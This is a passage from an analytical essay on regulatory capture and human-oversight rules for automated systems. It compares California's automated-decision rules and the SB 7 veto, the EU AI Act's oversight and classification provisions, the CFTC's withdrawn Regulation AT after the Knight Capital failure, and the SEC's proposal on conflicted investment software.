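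The legislature passed SB 7, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He wrote in his veto message that he shared the concern about harm to workers, but objected that the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements on businesses using even innocuous tools and restricted employers too broadly. He also thought the CPPA's new rules should have a chance to work before the state legislated further.

The agency's rules were a poor substitute for the bill. Employers did not have to comply with them for another 14 months, and the rules do not require anyone to review a dismissal. Newsom had also spent the previous year urging the agency to narrow them. CalChamber had told the agency to leave the subject to elected representatives, but after the legislature approved the bill, Newsom pointed to the agency. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but together they left workers without the human review the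 legislature had approved.

The governor had a real reason to object to the notices, however. A duty to disclose every scheduling tool would create a lot of paperwork and might not prevent any unfair dismissals. McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. A bill that kept human review and dropped the broad notices would be a better test of the governor's reasons, because it would remove his first objection.

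### How much of this amounts to capture

The agency's rules clearly shifted toward industry's position. The agency published a broad definition, industry asked for a narrower one, and the final text exempts most of the assisted decisions that industry wanted excluded.

It is less certain that the shift was away from the public interest. Proposition 24 set the goal of strengthening privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", a phrase CalChamber quoted to the agency. People lost protection compared with the agency's first draft, but the agency could defend that loss as the balance voters had asked for in the initiative, particularly if the new test for human involvement proves enforceable. The rule still gives people rights over decisions made without human involvement, so any capture here would be weak on Carpenter and Moss's scale.

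The evidence that industry caused the shift is stronger than in the European case. The agency credited public comments, its director acknowledged industry's concerns, and the wording matches a request CalChamber had made three months earlier. This meets the test, which requires only that industry be a plausible cause of an appreciable part of the change. The evidence doesn't show how much of the change was due to industry rather than to the governor or to Mactaggart, who had reached much the same view before the consultation began.

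The veto of SB 7 is a weaker candidate for regulatory capture. It went against the public interest as the legislature had expressed it in its vote, and industry had openly asked for it. But Newsom vetoed the bill under his own name and published his reasons, so voters could hold him responsible. They couldn't do that when his office was privately advising the agency's staff.

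## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

In California, a business can avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a competent person review the output. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, so a firm can avoid the duty by keeping its system out of that class. The oversight duty changed little between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and the final law in 2024, but the classification rule gained a large exemption.

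### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The maker of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text published by the European Commission lists what the people assigned to this task must be able to do:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
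- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The maker has to provide for these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build safeguards into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the customer to carry out. Article 26 of the Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

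Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applications. The maker must supply a screen that lets an employee understand a score and override it, and the bank must choose and train the employee. If the bank then gives each employee 400 cases a day, the maker has still met its obligation, but whether the bank has depends on how a regulator interprets the Act's phrase "necessary support".

Except in biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to review individual decisions. A bank could let its software refuse loan applicants automatically while an employee watches for malfunctions. An applicant who wants a human to reconsider a refusal has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

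### Why classification matters more than the duty

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas including hiring, credit scoring, education, policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that these make up 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market.

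High-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and security. Softening the oversight duty in Article 14 would leave these requirements in place, while removing a product from the high-risk class would free the firm from all of them. One would therefore expect firms to lobby harder over the classification than over the wording of Article 14.

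The drafts fit that expectation. The European Commission's original proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), already included the override, the stop button and the warning about automation bias in Article 14. Lawmakers later loosened some of the wording. The proposal required overseers to "fully understand" the system, but the 2024 version only required them to "properly understand" its relevant capacities. That change is reasonable because nobody fully understands a large neural network. Lawmakers also let governments waive the two-person check on biometric matches in policing and migration, which was a concession more to public authorities than to companies.

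Other changes made the duty stricter. The final text requires a system to be in a safe state after someone stops it, and requires the two people who check a biometric match to be competent and to check it separately. It also requires customers to appoint competent overseers, whereas the 2021 proposal required them to follow the maker's instructions but not to appoint overseers.

### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

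The 2021 proposal classified every system with a purpose listed in Annex III as high-risk. Both the Council and the Parliament then added exemptions.

| Text | When a system on the list is not high-risk | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Never | Nobody needs to |
| Council, December 2022 | Its output is "purely accessory" to the decision and unlikely to cause significant risk | The maker |
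| Parliament, June 2023 | It poses no significant risk of harm | The maker, who must notify an authority that has three months to object |
| Final law, 2024 | It meets one of four conditions and does not profile people | The maker, who must record the assessment and register the system |

Article 6(3) sets out the four conditions, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 6*. A system is exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a filter that lets makers "self-declare" that their systems are not high-risk. Its example of a narrow procedural task is turning unstructured data into structured data.

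Such a task can still affect who gets a job. Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications, and software enters the degree and years of experience from each CV in a table. A recruiter sorts the table by experience and reads the top 100 CVs. The software misreads the dates on 3% of the CVs, mostly those in foreign formats, and records ten years of experience as one year. Sixty applicants rank lower in the table than they should, and the recruiter has no reason to open their files.

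The 2021 proposal would have required the maker to design this software so that a recruiter could notice the fault, for instance by flagging doubtful entries. Under the 2024 law, the maker can claim the exemption, and then it has no duties under Article 14 and the employer does not have to assign a trained overseer. If the software also scored the applicants, it would be profiling them and would remain high-risk whatever the maker claimed.

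A regulator could reject the maker's claim, order the maker to comply, and fine it if it had misclassified the software to avoid the rules. But the regulator would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and the sixty applicants are unlikely to alert it because they do not know that a table exists.

### The case for exempting simple tools

The Commission's original list classified systems by field of use and took little account of what the software does. A program that converts CVs into a table would have been subject to the same rules as one that ranks candidates. The California draft had a similar fault in its treatment of spreadsheets. If every minor tool needs a trained overseer, firms will probably appoint overseers in name only, which could weaken oversight of the systems that need it.

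Companies also had trouble telling whether their systems were high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 systems under the proposal. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not decide about the remaining 40%. The problem is real, though an organisation that promotes AI has an interest in finding the law unclear. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that even the Act as amended in 2026 demands too much of high-risk systems.

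These are good reasons for some exemption, but they do not explain why the maker should decide whether its own product qualifies. Parliament's version also exempted low-risk tools, but it gave an authority the chance to object. In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations asked lawmakers to restore the Commission's original wording, arguing that makers would have an incentive to declare their own products harmless.

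The scope of human oversight will depend heavily on how regulators interpret the four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment in May, include practical examples. The Act required final guidelines by 2 February 2026, but they were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Firms have therefore had another chance to argue about that scope without having to seek changes to the Act.

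### What the lobbying records show

Corporate Europe Observatory has done the most detailed work on corporate lobbying over the Act, and obtained many of its documents through freedom-of-information requests. Its study *Byte by byte*, published during the final negotiations in 2023, found that 66% of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the Act that year, and 86% of those held by senior Commission officials, were with corporate interests. The group also obtained a document in which Meta sent governments 134 pages of proposed changes.

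The meeting counts are good evidence of unequal access, especially at the Commission, but they don't show what anyone asked for. Meetings in 2023 are also a poor explanation for the origin of the exemption, since the Council had already adopted its version in December 2022. They could at most have influenced Parliament's version and the final compromise, which dropped the authority's right to object.

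An earlier study, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, says that large technology companies lobbied for "self-assessments of high-risk AI systems" while the Commission was still drafting the proposal. Self-assessment could mean that a maker checks for itself, without an outside auditor, whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. The 2021 proposal already allowed this for most systems on the high-risk list. Self-assessment could also mean that a maker decides for itself whether its system is high-risk at all, which Article 6(3) later allowed. A company that asked for self-assessment before 2021 may have wanted only to check its own compliance.

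In September 2022, OpenAI sent the Commission a paper, later published by *Time*, arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. OpenAI was trying to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk class, and its argument had little to do with narrow or preparatory tasks.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that in 2023 the largest companies focused their lobbying on general-purpose AI models, also called foundation models. European governments and start-ups joined them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had both argued against strict rules, and one of Mistral's advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister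 until 2022. The governments also had a reason of their own to resist binding rules, as they hoped European companies would catch up with American ones. They got only part of what they wanted, because the final law puts binding duties on developers of such models.

That dispute received heavy press coverage, while the filter for high-risk systems attracted much less notice. Business did better on the technical question than on the prominent one, as Pepper Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict. The filter may also have passed easily because most governments thought it sensible.

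### Standards committees

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop button must work or how a maker should help users resist automation bias. Technical standards are supposed to settle these questions. Firms don't have to follow the standards, but regulators presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to the matching harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal.

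In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. Those bodies nominate experts to a joint committee, JTC 21, which does most of the drafting. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, which favours companies over charities and unions. Corporate Europe Observatory's study of the committee, *Bias baked in* (2025), found that more than half of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten for civil society.

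A corporate majority does not prove that the standards will be weak. The engineers who build these systems know best how to make them stop safely, the national bodies cast the votes, and the Commission can refuse to list a poor standard. But the arrangement gives the regulated firms the informational advantage that Laffont and Tirole described. Outsiders also have difficulty studying it, because standards bodies do not publish members' comments on drafts.

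JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, record-keeping and transparency. The Commission asked for measures that let users understand, monitor, interpret and influence a system, which leaves the committee a wide choice. It could let a maker meet the duty on automation bias with a warning in the manual, or require the maker to plant errors in test cases and measure how many of them users catch. Both are compatible with Article 14, but the second costs far more and would provide real evidence that oversight works.

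Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold makers and user organisations jointly accountable. Joint accountability would address the case of the overworked bank employee, whose caseload the maker does not control.

The standards committee missed its original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. By then, one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. In the meantime, national regulators have offered guidance, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of compliance.

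### The delay of 2026

Missing standards gave firms a strong argument for postponing the high-risk duties. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the technology associations CCIA and DigitalEurope used the Commission's consultation that autumn to ask for a delay until at least 12 months after the standards or other guidance became available, and Meta asked the Commission to "pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act. The French and German governments also called for a one-year delay.

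In November 2025, the Commission used the AI part of its Digital Omnibus to propose a delay. Its slides for governments, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), explain that the duties would start after the Commission had confirmed that enough support was available, or on a final date at the latest. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), turned the final dates into fixed start dates.

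| Text | Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission proposal, 2025 | 6 months after the Commission's decision, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 12 months after the decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 |
| Final law, 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

CCIA and DigitalEurope had wanted the start date of the duties to depend on when standards or guidance appeared, rather than be fixed. *Making Simplification and Improvement Come True* (Wendehorst, 2026), a response from the European Law Institute, called the postponement regrettable but asked for definite dates if lawmakers thought a delay inevitable. If standards remain late, the fixed date gives companies less time than the associations' formula would have. The oversight standard had to be finished by 2 December 2026 to give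 makers of hiring software 12 months with it, and it was still a draft in late October.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. The Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly, and the delay moves that cut-off by 16 months for the listed uses. According to the new law's recitals, selling a single unit before the cut-off exempts every later unit of the same model. A maker that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without meeting Article 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The exemption may not last long for many products because software makers change them often, but it also gives makers a reason to avoid significant improvements.

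The 2026 law did not change the text of Article 14 but narrowed its reach. It removes AI in machinery, such as industrial robots, from the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. The Commission may also limit Article 14 and related duties for other products where existing EU law protects people at least as well. A new definition makes clear that software used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

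### A request that lawmakers partly refused

The makers of systems exempted under Article 6(3) had to enter them in a public EU database. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, asked the Commission to drop this requirement, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether. The Commission proposed to remove the requirement for exempt systems. It argued in its slides that makers would still have to document their reasoning and that authorities could investigate any system. Both points are true, but an authority can't request the documentation for a system it doesn't know about.

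Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that this proposal closely matched what the associations had written. The match is far closer than the one they found for Article 22 of the GDPR. Parliament and the Council then restored registration. The final law calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it shortens the entry. Makers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds. In the CV example, the public could learn that the maker considers its software a narrow procedural tool but not why, although national authorities can demand the full assessment.

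### Which parts of the test the evidence meets

The Act's stated purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting innovation. Judged by that purpose, Article 14 emerged from the negotiations largely intact and in places stronger. The documented lobbying concentrated on classification and general-purpose models, so this outcome isn't good evidence that lawmakers defeated industry.

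Article 6(3) moved the law toward industry's position by exempting systems that the Commission had first proposed to cover. It is harder to show that this change went against the public interest. Exempting trivial tools may well serve the public, but letting makers decide whether their own systems are exempt, without an authority's prior check, is more doubtful. Companies had sought self-assessment for years, which makes them a plausible cause, but governments wrote the first version of the exemption, and nothing published connects its four conditions to a particular firm's draft. At most this would be weak capture, since the law still covers the systems that score and rank people.

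The evidence about the delay is stronger. Firms asked for it openly, the Commission first refused and then agreed within five months, and the delay removed protection that people would have had from August 2026. According to its text, the 2026 law does not reduce the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with its permanent exemption for systems sold during the extra 16 months. This comes close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. But the official reason for the delay was also true. The standards and many of the national authorities were not ready, and enforcing the duties on time would have left firms guessing what compliance meant. Companies hold most of the identified seats on the committee whose lateness justified the delay. No evidence has emerged that they slowed its work, but they had little to lose if it ran late.

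## Automated trading and investment software

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff took 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program. A kill function is meant to stop such a program quickly. The failure became a standard example in a long argument between American regulators and trading firms over who must control trading programs and who may inspect them.

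### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traced the years-old fault to a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to signal to Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

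In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code, which reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it no longer had a working counter. It produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

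Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw the positions building up at the opening. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

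A kill function lets people stop a system before they understand what is wrong with it. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute the router ran. If losses had grown evenly, stopping it after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. But someone would also have needed the authority to use the kill function and a rule about when to do so. An automatic trigger would have been faster, and Knight already had one for some strategies in another part of the firm.

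Losses from a trading error pushed Knight Capital to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million fine was less than 3% of those losses. Knight was careless even though it stood to lose its own money if a program failed, which is the incentive trading firms often cite when they say they don't need a regulator to make them careful.

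### What Regulation AT would have required

Knight traded shares. Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price, come under a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Automated systems took part in over 60% of the futures volume that the agency examined for the two years to October 2014. In late 2015 its commissioners unanimously proposed the rules in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually called Regulation AT. The main provisions were these:

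- Registration. Firms that used automated systems to trade their own money, with a direct electronic connection to an exchange, would have to register. The CFTC estimated that the rules would cover 420 firms, about 100 of them newly registered.
- Controls at three levels. The trading firm, its broker and the exchange would each have to limit the size, price and number of orders before they reached the market.
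- A kill function. Trading firms would need a system that could immediately disengage automated trading, cancel waiting orders and block new ones.
- Testing and monitoring. Firms would have to test their programs before use and have trained staff watch them in operation.
- Source code. Firms would have to keep the code of their trading programs and let the CFTC inspect it like any other business record, without a subpoena.

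The three levels were meant to back each other up. If a program sends an order for 50,000 contracts when the trader wanted 50, the firm's own size limit should stop it, but the bug that caused the error may also have disabled that limit. The broker's limit should then catch the order, and if it doesn't, the exchange's should. Knight had checks on orders before they entered its router, but too few on the orders the router sent out.

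Regulation AT therefore sought to limit autonomy through testing before use, automatic limits during use, and people who could stop the system when those failed. It did not require anyone to approve individual trades, which would have been impossible because they happen in thousandths of a second.

### Objections about cost, secrecy and legality

The CFTC received 54 letters on the proposal, and 19 more after it held a public discussion in June 2016. DSG sorted the first 54 by topic and organisation, and its summary shows that the objections varied widely in quality.

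Many objections concerned cost. Exchanges and fund associations said the agency had underestimated it and that three sets of similar controls were wasteful. The Managed Funds Association (MFA), which represents hedge funds, argued that the definitions would cover far more than 420 firms. It calculated that if only half of the registered fund operators and trading advisers used automated execution, they alone would number at least 1,270. Other objections concerned staffing. MFA and SIFMA AMG, an association of asset managers, said it would be burdensome to have a staff member watch trading continuously. The Mercatus Center, a research institute, said that separating traders from monitors would hurt small firms.

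The industry was split on the kill function. The Futures Industry Association (FIA) did not want the CFTC to mandate it. The FIA thought that cancelling everything could block legitimate orders and that size and price limits prevented errors better. The exchange operator CME supported kill switches but warned that a mandate could increase the risk for some firms. For example, a trader who has bought one contract and sold another to balance it can be worse off if a switch cancels only one side. Citadel, one of the largest trading groups, supported kill switches at exchanges.

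The objections about secrecy were the most heated. A competitor who obtained a trading program's source code could copy or exploit the strategy that earns the firm its money. Firms doubted that the government could protect the code from hackers, and some argued that the code would be of little use in explaining a market disruption without the logs of what the program had done. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2016), in a joint letter with software and finance associations, opposed even the requirement to keep the code. Several trading firms and funds did not go that far. MFA, for example, was willing to keep code for five years if the government had to go through a legal process to get it.

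FIA, Citadel and others also objected on legal grounds, arguing that inspecting code without a subpoena might violate its owners' constitutional rights. A firm can challenge a subpoena before a judge, but it breaks the rules if it refuses a routine inspection of its records. CME questioned whether the CFTC had the power to make these traders register, and MFA argued that forcing firms to comply with their brokers' requirements could unlawfully delegate public authority to private companies.

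Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform, which campaign for stricter financial regulation, and the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy supported regulators' access to source code. Better Markets said that without it, regulators would have to reconstruct a manipulative program from market data alone. The three groups had far fewer allies than their opponents did, and they were arguing against specialists who ran the trading systems.

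### What the trade associations offered instead

After the discussion in June 2016, five associations of traders, brokers, funds and banks agreed on a common position. In a letter published by FIA (2016), they accepted that every electronic order should pass through controls before it reached the market, whoever had sent it. They said the controls should reduce the risk of orders that were too large, clearly mispriced or too numerous. They objected to the CFTC specifying how the controls should work, to making the controls depend on registration, and to any access to source code without a legal process. They proposed that, if the agency insisted on a role for registration, a registered firm, either the trader or its broker, should run the controls on each order.

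The offer was serious, and on one point it was broader than the CFTC's proposal, which covered only automated trading. Manual trading can also disrupt a market, for example when someone types an extra zero.

In November 2016 the agency moved much closer to the associations' position. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) extended the controls to all electronic trading, cut the levels of control from three to two and replaced annual compliance reports with a certification, as the letter had suggested. It also limited the rules for trading firms to firms that averaged at least 20,000 contracts a day. The agency expected about 120 firms to qualify, and Mondaq put the number of new registrants at about 50. The agency would obtain source code only by subpoena or by a special demand that the commissioners themselves had approved.

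The agency did refuse some requests. Several associations wanted to exclude programs that merely route orders, a category that included Knight's program, but the agency replied that nobody had given it persuasive evidence that these were less risky than other automated systems. The agency also kept the registration requirement and set a volume threshold that some of the associations had opposed.

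| Provision | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision | 2020 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firms directly covered | About 420 | About 120 | None |
| Who must run controls | Trading firm, broker and exchange | Trading firm or broker, and exchange | Exchange |
| Kill function | Required | Still required | Not named |
| Access to source code | Inspection on request | Subpoena, or a demand approved by the commissioners | Subpoena |
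| Regular reports | Annual reports to exchanges | Annual certification | None from trading firms |

The dispute continued after the concessions. The commissioners approved the revision 2 to 1, and the dissenter, Christopher Giancarlo, objected mainly to obtaining source code without a subpoena (FIA, 2016). In December eight industry groups asked for another 180 days to comment (FIA, 2016). The agency moved the deadline from January to May 2017, and by then a new president had made Giancarlo acting chairman. In the 27 letters on the revision, commenters repeated that the rules were too prescriptive and their benefits too small for the cost. SIFMA AMG (2017), one of the five associations behind the joint letter, now told the agency that moving forward with Regulation AT was "not necessary".

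### The withdrawal and its replacement

The CFTC then took no action on the proposal for three years. On 25 June 2020 its commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw it. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) attributes the decision to feedback and further consideration. It also rejects future use of the main ideas that firms had fought: registering more kinds of trader, setting detailed rules on controls, and requiring access to source code without a subpoena.

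Its account of the consultation is one-sided. It lists four views from the first 54 letters, all hostile, and leaves out the groups that had supported the rule. It adds that all 19 later letters "expressed concern", but that could mean the writers thought the rule was too weak or too strict. Commissioner Rostin Behnam pointed out in his dissent that Better Markets and Americans for Financial Reform had found the original proposal too flexible.

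On the same day the agency proposed three principles, which it adopted in December 2020. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange complies if its rules and controls are reasonably designed for the purpose, and the CFTC decides whether they are.

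Heath Tarbert, the chairman, argued that Regulation AT would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although trading volumes and computing power had since grown enormously. He also said that exchanges understand the risks better than the regulator does. That is a sensible reason to give exchanges some freedom, but Laffont and Tirole would expect capture where the regulated know more than the regulator. Much of the evidence that voluntary controls were working came from the industry. The FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) describes the principles as based on "extensive discussions with FIA members and other market participants", and notes that the agency's staff cited FIA surveys. Firms that answer a trade association's survey on risk controls are probably more careful than those that do not.

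The dissenters thought the principles changed almost nothing. Behnam observed that they ran to three sentences, against more than six pages for Regulation AT, and asked whether they did anything more than create "a box to check". His best example was from the autumn of 2019, when automated messages in one interest-rate futures market reportedly increased the volume of data tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties and cut off repeat offenders only afterwards, and Behnam believed that compulsory limits on messages could have prevented the surge. Dan Berkovitz, the other commissioner who opposed the withdrawal, voted to publish the principles for comment but noted that a regulation already required exchanges to have risk controls. He conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far".

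The majority's own case partly supports the dissenters. In the final version of its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, the CFTC said exchanges were already addressing most, if not all, of the risks, and it listed kill switches among the tools in use. If so, the principles mostly wrote existing practice into law. They also required less of trading firms and brokers than the five associations had offered in 2016, when the associations accepted that a trader or its broker should be responsible for controls on every order. After the withdrawal, CFTC rules from 2012 still required many brokers to screen orders automatically. But a firm trading its own money without registering still had no direct duty to the CFTC to test its programs or be able to stop them, and had to follow only the exchange's rules.

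Among the letters that followed the 2016 discussion, DSG (2016) recorded a suggestion to drop the source-code provision and complete the less controversial parts. This compromise would have let the commissioners keep the kill function and the testing duties.

### Where the commissioners went next

Brian Quintenz, who voted for the withdrawal, called the source-code provision "likely unconstitutional" and argued that exchanges and firms already had every reason to control their risks. He left the CFTC in 2021 and joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an adviser on cryptocurrency, later becoming head of policy for its cryptocurrency business. This move is weak evidence that he favoured a future employer when he voted on Regulation AT. Andreessen Horowitz mainly invests in start-ups, and it is not among the organisations whose letters DSG summarised. The firm wanted light regulation,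 so a commissioner who favoured it would have been attractive even if he had never thought about his next job.

Tarbert's career is more relevant. In 2021 the former chairman became chief legal officer of Citadel Securities, one of the largest automated trading firms and part of the group that had objected to the source-code provision. No published evidence shows that he and the firm discussed a job before the vote, and his general preference for flexible rules was already on record.

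Commissioners' experience in the private sector did not predict their votes either. Architzel, Berkovitz and colleagues (2015) explained the proposal to clients of the law firm WilmerHale in *CFTC Proposes “Regulation AT” for Automated Trading*. Berkovitz later voted as a commissioner to keep the proposal under consideration.

### The controls that did pass

Regulators did impose controls on automated trading elsewhere. In November 2010, the SEC adopted its Market Access Rule, which makes brokers responsible for automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set credit or capital limits. Some brokers had previously let customers send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name without checking them. Each broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

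The rule was in force when Knight failed but did not prevent the failure. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then mistakenly certified only that Knight had "processes" in place. But the rule let the SEC punish the firm afterwards and make it hire an outside consultant. It does not mention a kill function, though the SEC found that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

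European law is more explicit. The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) became law in 2014 and has applied since January 2018. Its detailed rules require a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it is connected to. The firm must know which program and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Staff must monitor trading in real time and receive alerts within five seconds of a problem.

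MiFID II contains provisions similar to those that American firms fought hardest. High-frequency traders need a licence even if they trade only their own money. National regulators can demand a description of a firm's strategies, limits and controls, and then ask for more information about its systems. They need no subpoena for either request, though both are less intrusive than routine inspection of source code.

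In 2012 the European Parliament voted to make traders keep each order open for at least half a second, which would have ended many high-speed strategies. Traders objected, and a review commissioned by the British government had advised against the idea. The final directive omitted it.

### Why some controls survived

Crises do not explain well why the SEC's Market Access Rule succeeded but the CFTC's Regulation AT failed. The SEC proposed its rule in January 2010, before the Flash Crash of 6 May, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. It adopted the rule six months after the crash, which may have made the rule harder to oppose. Regulation AT followed both the Flash Crash and Knight's failure, and the CFTC still withdrew it. A crisis seems to make opposition awkward only for a limited period, and the CFTC took more than five years after the crash to publish a first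 draft.

Public attention explains even less. Michael Lewis's bestseller *Flash Boys* made high-speed trading famous in 2014, a year before the CFTC proposed its rule, but did not create lasting pressure for it. Most of the people who wrote to the agency worked in the markets, and the agency voted to withdraw the rule in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Pepper Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict roughly that, but voters were no more familiar with the technical details of MiFID II.

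The industry's own interest in stable markets explains more. Exchanges lose business when trading breaks down, and a broker may have to pay for a customer's mistake. FIA, quoted by Markets Media about its third letter, said the controls it recommended were "widely in operation in the industry". Firms still have a reason to want such controls made compulsory, because each check takes time and a careful firm can lose trades to a careless one. The CFTC had warned in its 2015 proposal of a race toward weaker controls, and a rule that binds everyone protects careful firms from that competition. This helps explain why the associations accepted limits on every order but fought registration and access to code, which would have exposed each firm to the regulator without protecting it from its rivals.

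Yet firms in Europe had the same interests and had to accept licensing and demands for information. The outcome differed because European lawmakers made the decision themselves, writing the duties into a directive that a change of government in one country, or of leadership at one agency, could not undo. The CFTC was using its general powers to write a rule that Congress had not specifically ordered, and it had not finished when the presidency changed hands. Industry attacked the provisions that went against its interests, but the whole proposal fell because of the delay, including the parts that firms said they could accept.

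### Software that steers investors

The SEC's proposal of July 2023 concerned a different risk, that software may work as designed but serve the broker rather than the customer. Suppose a brokerage app can suggest either an index fund, which would earn the broker $1, or a risky options trade, which would earn it $5. Software designed to maximise the broker's revenue will learn to suggest the options trade to the customers most likely to accept it, even when the fund would suit them better. The SEC had been studying such prompts since 2021, when speculation by users of trading apps sharply drove up the share price of the retailer GameStop.

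The proposal applied to brokers and investment advisers that used "covered technology" in their dealings with investors. It defined this as any model, algorithm or similar process that optimises for, predicts, guides, forecasts or directs investment-related behaviour or outcomes. A firm would have to identify every case where the technology took the firm's own interest into account, and determine whether this put that interest ahead of the investor's. If so, the firm would have to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. In the example, the broker could remove revenue from the calculation, or give the customer's interest enough weight that revenue no longer changed the suggestion. Telling customers about the conflict would not be enough. The SEC argued that disclosure does little when software sends frequent, personalised prompts that even the firm may struggle to explain.

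The proposal limited what software may optimise more than it required a human to be present. The broker could let the app send every suggestion by itself, provided the firm's revenue did not distort the choice. Having an employee read out a distorted suggestion over the telephone would not have avoided the rule, because the proposal covered that too. It only marginally fits the definition of an autonomy-limiting rule, through its requirement that firms evaluate and test the technology before using it. Limiting what the software optimises was probably a better design for this harm than requiring human approval, because an employee who approves the software's suggestions may share the firm's interest in selling them.

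The SEC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 to publish the proposal. Associations including SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, and MFA asked the SEC to withdraw it. Their best argument was that its definition of covered technology had no real limit. The SEC acknowledged that the definition could include basic financial models in spreadsheets, although it said firms could check these more simply. Firms would have had to review thousands of ordinary tools to find the few that steered customers. The California privacy agency had a similar problem with spreadsheets and solved it by narrowing its rule.

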